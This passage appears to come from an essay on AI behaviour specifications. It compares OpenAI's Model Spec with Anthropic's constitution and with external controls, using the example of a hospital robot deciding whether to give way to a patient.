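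Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He argues that its five values "remain deontological principles and rules of action", unlike Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The new Spec still has firm limits and a chain of command that determines whose instructions prevail. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict.

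The Spec discusses the spirit of an instruction at length. A passage Mowshowitz quotes warns against following instructions only literally, because that fails in cases nobody anticipated. It warns equally against the model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it but should leave the decision to them.

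This works well when the user bears most of the consequences. In the corridor, a visitor who insists on an immediate answer does so at the patient's expense, and respect for the visitor's choice doesn't settle whether the robot should stop. The chain of command ranks the hospital's instructions and the user's requests, but the patient on the trolley may have given no instruction. The model then has to consider the patient's claim under harm minimization or care, and judge how much it counts. A community norm already answers that question, because the people on the ward demand that everyone make way for patients, including those who say nothing themselves.

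Both approaches start with fixed limits and allow for local norms. They differ most in cases that neither the limits nor the norms cover, where OpenAI relies on the model's judgment and Scheutz relies on tests and controls outside the model. A hospital could reasonably let the model decide how to word an apology but require a separate program to check any movement near a patient.
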